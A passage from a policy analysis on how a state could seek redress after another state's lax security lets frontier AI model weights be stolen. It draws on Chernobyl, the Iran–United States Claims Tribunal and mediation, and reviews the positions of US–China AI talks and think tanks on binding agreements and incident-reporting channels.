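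The third term may be worth more to State B than the money, because a payment alone does not make another theft less likely. The term could also reassure State C, which would not be a party to the settlement. But State C would get no acknowledgement that State A had broken the treaty. If major powers always settled this way, nobody would establish how much care the weight-security duty requires.

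### Why nobody claimed for Chernobyl

Chernobyl resembles State A's leak more closely than any of the claims that were paid, because dangerous material escaped from a badly supervised facility and crossed borders. On 26 April 1986, a reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive material over much of Europe. Governments destroyed milk and vegetables and compensated their farmers. The United Kingdom kept restrictions on some sheep farms until 2012. No state brought a formal claim against the Soviet Union, though a few, including the United Kingdom, reserved the right to do so.

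A claim against the Soviet Union faced several legal obstacles. The Soviet Union had not joined either of the main conventions on liability for nuclear accidents, and had not accepted the jurisdiction of any court that could have heard the claim. Customary law required states to prevent serious cross-border harm, but the standard of care for a reactor was unclear. Much of the foreign loss also came from governments' own food bans, which were based on radiation limits that differed between countries, so the Soviet Union could argue that some of the bans were excessive.

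Governments also had political reasons for restraint. France, West Germany, the United Kingdom and others had their own reactors, and a successful claim would have set a precedent that could be used against them after a future accident. They wanted the Soviet Union to explain what had happened and make its other reactors safer, which it was more likely to do if it was not defending a lawsuit.

After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until monitors at a Swedish power station detected the radiation. That September, states adopted two conventions under the IAEA. One requires early notification of a nuclear accident that could affect other countries, and the other deals with emergency assistance. Foreign governments later paid for most of a new steel shelter, costing about €1.5 billion, to reduce the danger from the reactor rather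 than try to recover their losses.

Countries that host frontier AI developers are likely to show each other the same restraint. If the United States claimed compensation for a leak from a Chinese developer, it would help establish a rule that China could use after an American leak. State B has some advantages over Chernobyl's neighbours, including a treaty duty, a documented warning and invoices from an identifiable attack. These would strengthen its claim, but the other governments would still fear becoming the next defendant. State B would be more likely to press its claim if it had no frontier developer of its own.

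### Claims tribunals and mediation

A single payment is unsuitable if attackers have used a stolen model against thousands of companies. Two governments can instead create a claims tribunal to decide individual cases under an agreed procedure.

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal is the best-known modern example. Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage in Tehran in November 1979, and the United States froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets. In January 1981, with Algeria mediating, Iran agreed to release the remaining 52 hostages and the United States agreed to unfreeze the assets. They also agreed to send most of the outstanding commercial claims to the tribunal, which sits in The Hague and has three Iranian, three American and three neutral members.

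A security account for paying successful American claimants received $1 billion of the money that the United States released, and Iran had to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. Companies and people with claims of at least $250,000 could present them directly to the tribunal. The governments handled the smaller claims, and in 1990 they settled almost all of them for a lump sum of $105 million. The tribunal has awarded more than $2.5 billion to American claimants. Some of the large claims between the two governments were still pending more than 40 years after the tribunal opened.

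The Hague tribunal could pay because one side already held money that the other wanted back. State B would need something similar, such as State A's agreement to deposit $300 million before the first hearing. It could try to get this by freezing State A's assets, but if State A were a major power, it could freeze State B's assets in return. Without a deposit, a tribunal's awards may go unpaid. The UN Compensation Commission paid out about $52 billion for Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, using Iraqi oil revenue. The Security Council ordered this after Iraq had lost the war, and nobody could impose such an arrangement on a permanent member.

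A government can enter mediation without risking an adverse ruling, because a mediator helps the two sides reach an agreement but cannot impose one. China has promoted this method through the International Organization for Mediation, which is based in Hong Kong. More than 30 countries signed its founding convention there on 30 May 2025, and the organization opened that October. It offers to mediate disputes between states, between a state and a foreign investor or other foreign national, and between private parties in international business.

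Mediation suits China's insistence on state consent, and its confidentiality would help in a dispute about a developer's security. A country in Asia or Africa with a claim against China might find the organisation useful. The United States has not joined and would probably not trust a body that China initiated and hosts, especially with secret information about an American developer's defences. In a dispute between the United States and China, a third country would be a more realistic mediator, as Algeria was between the United States and Iran in 1981.

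### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the American administration changed. President Trump and President Xi agreed on a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent afterwards described a plan for best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Keeping models away from criminals and terrorists is also the main purpose of a weight-security duty, so the two governments have at least identified the right problem.

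After another summit in September, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent said the presidents had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the summit included this. None of these announcements obliges either country to keep model weights secure.

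Part of the difficulty is organisational. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in both governments, the officials who know how to test advanced models are not the ones with authority. The American centre that tests frontier models, for example, cannot block a release. It predicts that the dialogue will take at least one to two years to produce a mixture of technical exchanges, political oversight and limited confidence-building measures. After a leak, each country would need one office that could both understand the other's warning and order companies to act on it, but neither appears to have one.

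### Whether to sign anything

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, want the dialogue to remain a technical exchange without binding terms. Officials would regularly share methods for testing models, preventing misuse and keeping AI systems within secure environments. Each country would adopt whatever it found useful, without asking for a concession in return. They cite the 2024 statement by President Biden and President Xi that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which neither country made conditional on the other's conduct. They think agreeing on red lines for matters such as model theft is too ambitious for the next phase, and they would keep export controls out of the talks.

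This approach could improve security quickly, because a developer can adopt better protections for its weights without waiting for a treaty. Both governments would also avoid arguing over who broke the rules. But a country that has promised nothing cannot be in breach, so if State A had only attended technical meetings and then ignored its inspector, State B would have no treaty claim and would have to rely on retorsion or goodwill.

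The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but warns against signing anything, citing two earlier treaties. In 1922, five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, but Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building freely, while the others had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street expects AI limits to fail in the same way, because violations would be hard to detect and the country that complied would fall behind.

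R Street's argument is strong against limits on training or capability but applies less well to weight security. A country that secretly neglected the security of its models would gain some speed and save some money, but it would also make them easier for its rivals to steal. Inspections are the main danger for a country that complies, and a treaty could reduce that danger by restricting what inspectors may report.

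Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (National Institute for Public Policy), go further, arguing that China would sign an agreement in order to cheat, while American courts and institutions would make the United States comply. They consider China behind in advanced models and chips, and think any general slowdown would benefit it. They want the United States to restrict its rivals' access to chips, software and talent, and to move as fast as possible itself.

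Domestic law can constrain one party more than another, but the United States has also disregarded international obligations, as when it refused to pay Nicaragua. An inspector can check whether a developer has repaired a known flaw in the servers that hold model weights without judging what the model can do, so the claim that inspectors cannot check model weights is too broad for a security duty. Even if the United States develops AI as fast as possible without an agreement, it still has an interest in the security of Chinese models, because criminals could use a stolen Chinese model against American networks.

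In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese scholars are more hopeful about cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that AI could give small groups capabilities that once required a state laboratory, which benefits neither country. Xiao calls for better communication about major AI incidents, partly because a government could mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. Sun Chenghao, also at Tsinghua, suggests that the two countries discuss how to clarify responsibility when AI causes harm, but sees mistrust and verification problems as obstacles to deeper cooperation on military matters.

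Xiao also asks Washington to stop treating China only as a rival. American critics would reply that China should first deal with the companies accused of copying American models. Neither Tsinghua scholar proposes a binding duty or compensation, so their position is closer to MacCarthy and Schonander's than the two countries' political differences might suggest.

These views overlap most on the incident channel. R Street also favours a crisis channel, citing the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. If thieves copied a frontier model, a warning within hours would let the other country's banks, hospitals and power companies strengthen their defences before the first attack. A government might still hesitate to send a warning that could later serve as evidence of its negligence. The two countries could agree that neither will use such a warning as an admission of liability. The injured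 state could still prove its claim from other evidence, and the responsible state would have less reason to stay silent, as the Soviet Union did in the first days after Chernobyl.
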